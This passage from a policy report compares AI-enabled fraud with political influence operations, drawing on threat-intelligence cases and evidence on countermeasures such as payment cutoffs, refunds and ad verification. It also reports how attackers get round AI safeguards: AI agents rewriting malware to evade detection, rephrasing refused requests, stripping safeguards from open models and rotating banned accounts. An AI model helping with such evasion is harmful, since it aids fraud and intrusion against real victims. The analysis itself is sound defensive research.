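These three cases support the row on target choice. They also support the row on success, since the spy wanted designs, the criminals wanted something to sell and the activist wanted exposure. But there are only three cases, and Anthropic selected them as notable. Investigators also use targets to infer motive, so some of the agreement between the two is circular. The payment demands and the public search engine are better evidence because they show what the attackers did with the stolen data.

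The cases fit the other rows less well. The Russian operator had AI agents test the malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected, which is the persistence one would expect from a spy. But the ShinyHunters affiliates were also persistent, creating new credentials to get back in after a victim changed its passwords. The activist harmed many individuals separately by exposing their political ties and personal details, so ideological harm doesn't always fall on institutions.

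Sometimes the choice of targets doesn't reveal a motive. Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, at least two of them undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations, including shops, schools, energy companies and foreign governments. The operators collected material that matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities, but they did hands-on work only inside the networks of Chinese organisations. One of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. They could have been working for the state, practising, building a reputation or all three.

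### Does skill still indicate danger?

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, matching each user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Most users wanted help with preparation. Claude was used to develop malware by 560 of them, and only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in.

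The researchers also scored each user from 0 to 100 on how concerning their use of AI was, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. But they also found that users were asking for more help with work inside networks, which suggests that some of the change was real.

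Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The most skilled users didn't use many more techniques than the least skilled, averaging about 20 compared with about 16, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Users who had AI help them move through networks stood out more, with an average score of 56.4 compared with 46.8 for all users.

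The score measures Anthropic's level of concern and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may have excluded careful users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may also avoid Claude because Anthropic monitors it. If the best hackers are missing from the data, skill will seem to matter less than it does.

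The analysis also doesn't separate the accounts by motive, so while it can show that unskilled attackers may be dangerous, it can't show that criminals have become as capable as spies.

Anthropic claims in its September report that state hackers now differ from other attackers mainly in intent rather than sophistication. The Russian spy, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the lone activist all used AI agents to attack many victims in ways that would previously have required a team. The activist even found a way to create an administrator account on websites through a previously undocumented flaw.

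The evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed but doesn't show that it has closed. The Russian operator had tools for attacking Windows, Android and iPhones and could take over WhatsApp accounts without the owners noticing. The activist's known break-ins were mostly through websites and online services. Governments also have advantages that a language model can't supply, such as human agents, legal protection at home and the power to compel phone companies to cooperate.

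### Which old assumptions no longer hold

For decades, investigators took sophisticated attacks as a sign of state hackers and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. This rule can become unreliable even if the skill gap between criminals and state hackers narrows only partly, because criminals probably far outnumber state hackers.

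As an invented example, suppose there are 100 state groups and 1,000 criminal groups, and that 80% of the state groups but only 1% of the criminal groups can carry out an advanced attack. If the 80 capable state groups and 10 capable criminal groups all attack equally often, 89% of advanced attacks come from states. Now suppose AI raises the capable share of criminal groups to 20%. A state group is still four times as likely to be capable, but there are now 200 capable criminal groups, and only 29% of advanced attacks come from states.

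AI also now appears useful to state hackers. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues focused on criminals partly because states already had all the resources they needed and the models of the time seemed unlikely to add much. By 2026, the Russian operator was using AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. This doesn't show how much more the operator achieved, but automatically rewriting malware whenever a security product detects it saves even a government substantial work.

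Defenders can no longer assume that politically motivated amateurs will do little damage. Herley described hackers who wanted only recognition and settled for a few screenshots or a defaced web page. The activist in Anthropic's report stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and combined stolen data with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks. He didn't need to sell any of it, so the difficulty of turning access into money didn't protect his victims.

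Ordinary people and small organisations are also less protected by being unprofitable to attack. Herley counted spear phishing among the attacks that don't scale, because someone had to research each target. That no longer holds when generative AI cuts the research from half an hour to a minute. Small targets may still escape if criminals can't collect the money, but they can't rely on the effort of an attack to deter criminals.

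What an attacker does with stolen data is now better evidence of motive than how he got it, though he can fake both. The activist stored his victims' files on a leak site, as extortionists do. A government could go further by adding a ransom demand to an espionage operation, and the victim might never learn that the thief did not want the money.

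## Which countermeasures work against which motive?

Cutting off a scammer's payments can put him out of business, but it doesn't affect a government that pays for its own propaganda. Other measures, such as banning an attacker's accounts, could work against either. Researchers have measured how well several defences against spam and fraud work, while most claims about defences against propaganda rest on a few cases or on expert opinion. Almost none of these measurements separate attackers who use generative AI from those who don't.

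### Cutting off payments

The most detailed evidence that losing payments hurts an online business comes from research on email spam, done years before generative AI. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) built on the same research group's 2011 finding that three banks handled the payments for goods advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. A seller who lost a web address could replace it within minutes for a few dollars. Losing a bank could stop sales for weeks and cost the seller hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines.

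The researchers followed 40 businesses that sold counterfeit goods, such as drugs and software, and paid spammers a commission. Brand owners had begun making test purchases to identify the merchant account that received the money. They then complained to Visa or Mastercard, which told the seller's bank to act or face fines. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

McCoy and colleagues then checked what happened the next time someone tried to buy from the same business:

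| Next purchase after an account disappeared | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Failed | 21% | 18% |

Overall, complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks but hardly increased the share who could no longer sell at all. The results differed by product. Software purchases failed after 6 of 16 complaints (38%), compared with 18% of cases without a complaint. For drugs, the failure rate was lower after a complaint (13%, compared with 18%). These numbers are small, but messages from the sellers support the result for software. One business told its spammers to stop sending customers because its bank had "stopped working", and a participant in a Russian-speaking forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues credit the brand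 owners' persistence in pursuing every software seller and every new account.

The surviving sellers tried to keep investigators from making test purchases. Some telephoned new customers, asked for identity documents or sold only to people who had bought before. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* adds that payment processors working for counterfeiters share blacklists of suspected investigators. But these precautions also drive away real customers. After one drug seller began demanding photo identification, one of its spammers complained that only about 10% of his orders went through.

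Sellers can also switch to cryptocurrency, though their customers may not follow. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked database of vDOS, a website that knocked other sites offline for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch.

Among AI businesses, nudify services are most like these sellers, because their customers know what they are buying and can give up if paying becomes a nuisance. Unlike vDOS, a romance scammer can spend an afternoon teaching his victim to buy cryptocurrency, because she thinks she is investing her savings or helping someone she loves. Scam operations can also buy support from anonymous merchants who serve large-scale fraud on Telegram "guarantee marketplaces", according to a PYMNTS article by Elliptic,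 which sells cryptocurrency-tracing software. Closing one merchant's account would do little harm to a gang that can hire another the same day.

Payment bans can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. *Shut Up and Take My Money!* (Beebe, 2022) describes PayPal's 2003 announcement that it would stop handling payments for legal adult content. Many established businesses moved to other payment companies, but individual sex workers reported that companies had seized their money or closed their accounts without warning. A ban aimed at nudify services could do the same to lawful performers if processors judge a business by whether it involves sex rather than by whether the people pictured consented.

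### Advertising money and the companies that take it

Cutting off the income of a content farm or slop channel is easiest when the company that detects the abuse also makes the payments, as when Deezer withholds royalties for fake streams. Websites are harder to cut off because an owner banned by one advertising company can apply to another. The evidence that cutting off income works is mostly cases like the Macedonian sites that closed after losing AdSense, and no one appears to have published an operator's income before and after such a ban. Withholding money also works on people who post political content only for creator payments, but a state-funded page would lose very little.

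Scammers buy advertisements to find victims. A platform could require all advertisers to prove their identity, and those selling investments to show a licence. These checks would drive away some customers, including honest ones who don't want to complete them.

Reuters obtained internal documents that show how Meta weighed that cost. The stories, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, began in November 2025 with a report that Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud, which brought in about $7 billion a year. It banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and it charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more.

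Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion. But according to one document, it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, enough to cover that fine in less than two months. According to another document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue.

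Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. He said the higher prices for suspicious advertisers had reduced scam reports and, slightly, Meta's revenue.

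The $16 billion is useful evidence of Meta's incentives, since even if the true figure were half as large, it would be eight times the fines Meta expected. It is a poor measure of fraud because it also covers illegal casinos and banned medical products.

Meta's experience in China suggests that stricter enforcement works while it lasts. In 2024, Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team enforced the rules more strictly and cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and let new Chinese advertising agencies back in, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered its closure. There was no comparison group, but the share changed with enforcement in both directions, which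 is unusually direct evidence for this subject.

Dishonest advertisers get round checks by using the accounts of someone who has already passed them. Large Chinese agencies held accounts with special protection from removal, and smaller agencies rented these out. A consultancy hired by Meta found that advertisers also used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked them to prove their identity. Horwitz, one of the reporters, rented such accounts under his own name, and more than 20,000 people saw his advertisements promising a return of 10% a week. Verification therefore has to establish who is paying for the advertisement as well as who owns the account. A foreign propagandist who buys advertisements would face the same check, but this evidence doesn't show how many it would stop.

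### Making banks and platforms bear the losses

Governments can also change a company's incentives by making it pay for fraud it fails to stop. Britain has gone furthest with banks. Since October 2024, banks and other payment companies have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending them money. The sending and receiving companies split the cost of each refund, up to £85,000.

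Refunding victims takes nothing from the scammer, because the banks pay for it. The refund rule can reduce his profit only if it leads banks to block more payments, which raises r in the break-even formula.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator that made the rule, found that this probably happened. In the rule's first year, the value of such scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. Refunds rose from 54% of losses to 65%. Banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the estimated benefit was larger than the cost.

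The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Its main evidence that the rule reduced fraud is that banks said the rule had driven them to improve their controls, and that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. Firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to have better ones later even if nothing changes, so the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* overstates the evidence when it calls this second pattern a clear sign that the incentives are working.

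More recent figures look worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised push payment fraud rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, and the number of cases rose by 25%. These figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counted it when the victim sent the money. Someone deceived by a fake investment in early 2024 might not have realised until 2025, so losses could appear in UK Finance's figures long after the scam.

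The delay also affects Frontier Economics' result, because the firm had to leave out scams that victims had not yet reported. UK Finance objects that this undercounts slow frauds such as romance scams, whose victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. The objection is reasonable, although UK Finance's members pay for the refunds and so have an interest in showing that the rule doesn't work. By 2026 the rule was more than a year old, so old scams probably explain less of the increase than they did in 2025.

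Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. The consumer group Which? points to a sharp increase in fraudulent international transfers and transfers between customers of the same bank, which are both exempt. But refunds under the rule also reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), so fraud has probably increased in covered payments too. The rule seems to have made banks block more scams, but it didn't stop fraud from growing again.

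Critics of refunds worry about moral hazard, meaning that people might take less care if they expect to get their money back. The regulator found no evidence of a significant problem, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). One reason may be that only 24% of consumers know about the policy, as Frontier Economics reports.

British banks pay for scams, but 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 started on online platforms and accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) therefore calls for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose the strictest duties on the largest platforms. Given Meta's figures, fines would probably have to be much higher than the company expected in 2024 to outweigh the income.

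Australia and the European Union have both chosen to involve platforms in preventing scams. Under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, banks, phone companies and digital platforms have duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams once the government designates their industry. A company that breaks these duties can face penalties of around A$50 million and may have to compensate victims, but refunds aren't automatic.

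In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules under which a bank must refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. A platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and left it online would have to repay the bank. This gives platforms a reason to act on complaints but less reason to look for scams themselves, since they would owe nothing for an advertisement that deceived people before anyone reported it. The agreement includes a transition period, and neither system appears to have produced results comparable to Britain's.

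None of these rules affects propaganda, such as a fake speech that misleads voters, because there is no payment for a bank to refund.

### Does exposure deter a propagandist?

Governments and researchers often respond to a covert campaign by publicly naming whoever is behind it. This can help even if it doesn't deter the propagandist, because readers learn whom to distrust and platforms learn which accounts to remove.

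A Russian campaign known as Doppelganger, which copied the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel*, suggests that exposure and sanctions often don't stop influence operations. Researchers exposed the campaign in September 2022. The EU sanctioned the company behind it, the Social Design Agency, in July 2023, and the United States followed in March 2024. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses that the campaign was still using. *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), by the disinformation historian Thomas Rid, draws on leaked company documents to show that the company's staff treated alarmed Western coverage as proof of success. This makes sense for a contractor that only has to impress its client.

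Exposure should work better on actors who have something to lose in the country they target, such as an advertising agency with ordinary customers. Actors who expect no revenue may have other things to lose. For example, a front organisation that lobbies UN diplomats becomes useless once the diplomats know which government set it up. But a Russian company whose clients are all in the Kremlin is almost immune to exposure.

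Sanctions go further than naming because they freeze the target's assets and forbid companies to do business with it. But they depend on the target needing something from abroad. In December 2024, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it said had used generative AI to fill a large network of fake news sites. According to the Treasury, the organisation had already built its own server for its AI tools because foreign hosting companies might block it.

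Criminals who want to spend their money abroad are more exposed to confiscation. In October 2025, US prosecutors moved to confiscate bitcoin then worth about $15 billion from Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, whom they accused of running scam compounds with forced labour. A loss that large would matter to almost any business, but the case doesn't show that fraud fell, and other gangs may have taken over the customers.

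### Removing networks of accounts

Spammers, scammers and propagandists all need accounts, and many buy them in bulk. To test how well removal works, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and used them to train a detector. Twitter then suspended millions of accounts that fitted the same patterns as the purchased ones. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% were already suspended on delivery, but two weeks later the figure had fallen to 50%.

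The sellers had evidently begun to recover within two weeks, and they never raised their prices. A spammer who is shut down for two weeks loses that much income, and may decide the business isn't worth the trouble if it keeps happening. For a propagandist, the same interruption might matter little months before an election but be disastrous just before one. Timing therefore matters more for political networks. A platform that finds one early may have to choose between removing it at once and waiting until its owners have no time to rebuild, which leaves voters exposed in the meantime.

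The scam experts consulted by Kelley and colleagues thought AI would help both attackers and defenders and leave the balance between them much as it was, since platforms had used automated tools against organised, profit-seeking gangs for years. The election experts thought the balance had favoured attackers even before AI, partly because some attackers had the resources of a state. They also doubted that automated removal would work well, because deciding whether a political post is deceptive takes more judgement than recognising a fake shop.

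These are expectations, not measurements. Most of the researchers worked for Google. They spoke to only one group of eight to ten experts in each field, at Google's offices, and held the last workshop in January 2025. But the experts came from 15 countries and included people from charities, universities and law enforcement, so they weren't simply giving the industry's view.

### Laws against election deepfakes

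Fraud laws can punish scammers who use deepfakes without raising many free speech questions, because deceiving people to take their money is a crime almost everywhere. Political lies are usually not crimes, and the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a false statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

In 2024, California passed two laws to restrict election deepfakes. One banned knowingly distributing certain deceptive content about candidates near an election, and the other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement with a cloned voice, challenged the laws in court. In August 2025, a federal judge ruled against both, finding that the first violated the right to free speech and the second conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms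 from liability for what their users post.

South Korea has a much stricter rule. An amendment passed in 2023 bans deepfakes made for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. A ban like this avoids arguments over what is deceptive, but it covers deepfakes that deceive nobody, such as an obvious joke about a candidate.

Neither approach can do much about a propagandist in another country. Domestic campaigns with lawyers and a reputation to protect are the most likely to obey, and they already had reasons to avoid deceptive fakes.

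Laws on how a message is delivered may be easier to enforce than laws on its content. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in a primary. The US communications regulator fined him $6 million for breaking rules on disguised caller numbers. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of criminal charges, including voter suppression. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and that he wouldn't pay the fine. It was calculated to remove the profit from illegal calls, so it had little effect on someone who wasn't seeking profit.

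### Would a label change anyone's mind?

An AI label identifies content as machine-made, while provenance information records a file's origin and edits. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter requirements for art and satire. Honest users will comply, but scammers and covert propagandists have a strong incentive not to. Their content will be labeled only if the AI tool embeds a mark that survives copying or the platform detects that the content is AI-generated.

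Even a reliable label may not give people the information they need. In a 2025 experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the arguments changed participants' views or whether participants intended to share them.

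The messages in that experiment were honest arguments, so a label might do more against a fake video presented as a recording of a real event. Someone who learns that a candidate never gave a speech no longer has a reason to be angry about it. But a partisan may share a cartoon or an invented scene because it expresses what they already think, and they can keep thinking it after seeing a label.

Labels seem even less suited to stopping a payment. Honest companies also use AI to make advertisements, so a label on a picture of an investment adviser is little help in judging whether the investment exists. In a romance scam, the victim may never see a labelled image. British banks use a more relevant check called Confirmation of Payee. Before a customer pays, the bank tells them whether the name they typed matches the name on the receiving account. A scammer can still explain away a mismatch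 or recruit an account holder with a plausible name.

The election experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops were hopeful that provenance information would help dispel false claims. It might also help with what one harassment specialist called the "liar's dividend", where a politician caught on a real recording dismisses it as a deepfake. Provenance information can support a real recording only if the device that made the recording also stored that information.

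### Refusals and bans by AI companies

An AI company can train its models to refuse harmful requests and can ban users who keep making them. These measures don't depend on the user's motive, so they can be used when the motive is unknown. But much misuse consists of requests that look harmless, which these measures can miss. In Gressel and colleagues' test, content filters failed to recognise romance scams. A request for ten comments about electricity prices looks just as ordinary.

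Attackers who meet a refusal can rephrase the request or use another model. Experts in Kelley and colleagues' study said mainstream models were often easy to trick, and one harassment specialist said attackers were moving to open models as commercial chatbots became stricter. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without supervision and remove its safeguards. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead even though ChatGPT refused to help.

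Safeguards can also obstruct the people trying to stop the abuse. Kelley and colleagues give the example of a model that avoids every topic involving children, which blocks both offenders and child-safety workers. The workers may then have to turn to less secure open models. Kelley and colleagues suggest giving vetted defenders special access, though someone would have to do the vetting.

Bans disrupt small operators who depend on a commercial model, but the disruption can be tolerable, as it was for the Bangladeshi propagandist who rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A company that bans someone also learns how the operation worked, and sharing that information with others may be more useful than the interruption.

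### Sharing information and warning the public

A platform sees the advertisement, a messaging service carries the conversation and a bank handles the payment, so no single company sees the whole scam. The scam experts in Kelley and colleagues' study wanted all of them to share information with phone companies and the police, and specialists in the other fields also called for more cooperation. A bank that knew a customer had just replied to a suspicious investment advertisement would have a much better reason to delay the transfer. It would also learn a good deal about the customer's private life, so such sharing needs legal limits.

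Platforms already share hashes (digital fingerprints) of known violent extremist images, videos and texts. In early 2024, the main shared database contained more than 2.3 million hashes. A hash identifies copies of known material, so it is of little use against a generator that makes a new picture every time. Information about accounts, servers and payment routes should stay useful longer, because these are harder to replace than a picture.

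Political operations leave fewer of these traces, and acting on a government's tip requires more care than acting on a bank's tip about a thief. A ministry that reports its critics to a platform may be protecting voters or silencing opponents, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

Public education is cheap and popular, but its measured effects are modest. Researchers at UC San Diego's health system sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who had received training were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to fall for the emails. Warnings about specific AI tricks may also become outdated, as the advice to look for extra fingers in AI-generated images did.

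Some experts in Kelley and colleagues' study hoped to counter propaganda by using AI to write and test replies to extremist or false claims, but they said this work was at an early stage. Experiments in which a chatbot argues people out of conspiracy theories suggest that this approach could work on people who agree to talk to one. Defenders would have as much trouble finding such people as propagandists have had.

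The table rates the evidence that each measure reduces each kind of misuse. A weak rating means there is little good evidence, or the evidence suggests a small effect.

| Measure | Role it acts on | Evidence against profit-seekers | Evidence against political actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing merchant accounts | Seller and payment processor | Good for counterfeit software, mixed for drugs, untested for AI scams | None expected unless they sell something |
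| Withdrawing advertising and creator revenue | Owner of the page, channel or site | Moderate, mostly from cases | Weak, and only for people who post politics for money |
| Verifying advertisers | Advertiser, agency and platform | Moderate, from Meta's wider enforcement in China | Untested |
| Making banks refund victims | Banks | Moderate for covered payments, weak for fraud overall | None expected |
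| Public attribution | Client and contractor | Little studied | Weak as a deterrent |
| Sanctions and confiscation | Client, contractor and owner | Large sums at stake, effect on fraud unknown | Weak, since campaigns continued |
| Removing account networks | Operator and seller of accounts | Good for short disruption, weak for lasting effects | Little direct evidence, probably most useful near an election |
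| Election deepfake laws | Domestic campaigns and platforms | Not designed for fraud | Weak, with serious free-speech limits in the United States |
| AI labels and provenance | Audience | Weak | Weak for arguments, uncertain for fake recordings |
| Model refusals and bans | Operator and worker | Good for blocking some requests, weak for total harm | The same |
| Sharing information | Platforms, banks and investigators | Expert opinion | Expert opinion |
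| Public education | Victim or audience | Small effect in a large phishing trial | Promising in experiments, unproven at scale |

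## How should a risk assessment weigh the two?

Profit-motivated misuse appears to be common, and the defences against it have better evidence behind them than the defences against propaganda. Neither fact proves that it deserves more attention. That also depends on how much harm each case does, how much of the harm AI adds and how much of it extra work could prevent. Some invented figures show how easily these can change the ranking:

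| | Scams | Political operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harm per case | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Total harm | $50 million | $100 million |
| Harm that AI adds | $20 million (40%) | $10 million (10%) |
| Part of that harm that extra work could prevent | $1 million (5%) | $2 million (20%) |

Scams lead on the number of cases and the harm that AI adds, while political operations lead on total harm and the harm that extra work could prevent. With these figures, an analyst who looked only at the number of cases would wrongly prioritize scams.

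The first row also depends on what counts as a case. A scam compound that contacts a million people and defrauds 300 of them can be counted as one operation, a million attempts or 300 crimes. A propaganda campaign can be counted as one operation or 50,000 posts. Comparing the 300 crimes with the one campaign would make fraud look 300 times as common, although each is the work of one organisation.

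### Equal expected losses, different risks

Suppose criminals steal $1,000 from each of a million people every year, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that an event costing $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss from that event, meaning the average over a very long period, is also $1 billion a year.

The thefts are much easier to measure. If they are independent of one another, chance typically changes the yearly total by only about $1 million, so one year of good records is enough. Real totals vary more, because a gang with a new trick may steal from thousands of people at once, but the thefts still leave plenty of data.

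The rare event leaves almost no data for estimating its probability. If its yearly chance is 1%, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in a given decade. Analysts would learn little even from 50 years without one, which have a probability of 61% if the yearly chance is 1% and 95% if it is 0.1%. Those quiet years are only 1.6 times as likely under the lower figure, but the expected yearly loss is $1 billion at 1% and $100 million at 0.1%. Analysts therefore have to rely on models of how the event might happen, experiments on parts of it, and expert judgement.

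Safeguards against fraud are also easier to test than safeguards against the rare event. A bank whose customers suffer 10,000 of these thefts a year could show a new warning to a random half of its customers. If the warning prevents 10% of thefts, the bank should see about 4,500 in that half and 5,000 in the other, a gap about five times as large as chance would typically produce. Nobody can run that test on an event that has never happened. A fraud defence can also be a success if it stops 900,000 of a million attempted thefts a year, but a defence against the rare event may have to work the first time anyone needs it.

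Mistakes about fraud are easier to correct than mistakes about disasters. A regulator who underestimates thefts by half will probably find out from next year's figures, but one who underestimates the chance of a disaster by a factor of ten may not find out until it happens. This can justify more caution about the disaster than its expected loss suggests, especially if the loss would be too large for insurers or governments to absorb. On the other hand, a total in dollars doesn't show how much fraud hurts individual victims, for whom $1,000 may be a month's rent.

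Fraud and political manipulation only partly match the two sides of this example. Most propaganda campaigns are small and frequent, and a single cyber theft can be enormous. But the main political fear, that deception will decide a close national election, is much more like the rare event.

### The case for keeping politics high

Political harm could be very large and still be missing from any total in dollars, because a government that voters chose only because they were deceived has no market price. The harm may also be irreversible, since the winner may have appointed judges or started a war by the time anyone proves the deception. It may also stay hidden, because voters who believed a fake have no loss to report.

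Trust is even harder to measure than votes. Lai and colleagues found the general fear that AI will erode trust too abstract to measure, so their workshop considered the narrower fear that fabricated academic articles will erode knowledge. Even for this, researchers would need two baselines: how many unreliable articles journals rejected or retracted before AI, and how much people trusted scientific articles. Databases record retractions, but only editors and peer reviewers know about most rejections.

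These are good reasons not to count political harm as zero, but they don't justify treating it as unlimited. An analyst who can't put a dollar value on the harm can work backwards from the cost of fraud. Suppose fraud costs $1 billion a year and a wrongly decided national election would do $50 billion of harm. The expected political harm then equals the cost of fraud if AI deception has a 2% chance each year of changing the result of such an election. If the harm is $500 billion, a 0.2% chance is enough. People who disagree about the dollar value may still agree that the real chance is well above or below both percentages.

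Known campaigns have reached few people, which suggests a low chance of serious harm, but persuasion experiments have found strong effects, so the estimate should not be close to zero. The possibility of hidden harm should widen the analyst's range without raising the central estimate, because almost any imagined harm could be hidden. Irreversibility is also limited, since voters in a working democracy can usually replace a government within a few years, although many of its decisions outlast it.

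### The case for putting fraud first

Fraud has identifiable victims and recorded losses, and banks and platforms can test remedies, so those who pay for prevention can find out whether it worked and change course if it didn't. The recorded losses probably understate the harm. Lai and colleagues suggest adding the effects on victims' wellbeing and the cost of public services that victims use because they can no longer afford to pay for help.

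Being easier to measure doesn't make a harm more serious. An analyst who considers only risks with good data will keep finding that fraud matters most, because most of the data are about fraud.

The data are also weakest on uplift, which matters most to an AI risk assessment. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* notes that incident reports rarely specify which AI models criminals used or how existing defences performed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) similarly finds that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and related abuses are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The argument from measurement is therefore strong for fraud as a whole but much weaker for the part that AI causes.

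### How much does fraud research reveal about politics?

Someone who favours fraud research can reply that it also helps anticipate political tactics. Scammers and political operatives clearly need some of the same abilities, such as researching targets, faking identities and avoiding detection, so this argument doesn't depend on the weakly supported claim that scammers adopt new methods first. For example, election officials should want to know if scammers find a cheap way to create believable identities.

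A method that works for scammers may fail to persuade voters. Fraud research also gives little warning of surveillance or of attacks meant to kill. Fraud investigators should share what they find with election officials, but their work can't replace research on political effects.

### Why the gravest scenarios seldom involve profit

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities, has a threshold for models that could help people with only basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. The framework associates this threshold with terrorism by non-state actors, not with robbery or fraud.

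A risk assessment can reasonably assume that a biological attacker isn't seeking profit. A profit-seeker needs victims who can pay, a way to collect the money and a chance to spend it. An attack that killed thousands of people would provide none of these, and governments would hunt the attacker for the rest of his life. An infectious disease could also reach his own family. Someone who wants destruction for its own sake, or for a cause, may accept all of this.

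Extortion is the main exception, because an extortionist can make money by threatening a catastrophe he does not want to cause. He may still carry out the threat if nobody pays, or lose control of whatever he is threatening to use. Someone who wants only money may also sell a dangerous ability to a customer who wants to use it. An assessment that considers only the final attacker's motive would miss that supplier.

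Extortionists can also do far more damage than they intend. In May 2021, before generative AI was widely available, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company paid about $4.4 million. The criminals then said their goal was to make money, not to cause problems for society.

The profit motive and very severe harm overlap most in cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into an energy company and then claimed they could remotely control the current of electric car chargers in customers' homes. That was only their claim, but an extortionist who controlled physical equipment could make a much more frightening threat than one who had stolen a customer list.

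OpenAI's most serious cyber threshold doesn't depend on motive. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which would help a thief, a spy or a terrorist. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the first model the company considers to have reached the threshold.

### What safety frameworks include

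In a frontier safety framework, an AI company describes the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The main frameworks treat persuasion differently, and none of those below has a separate category for fraud.

OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 draft, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It dropped persuasion in April 2025 and, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), would instead address it through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voicing concerns.

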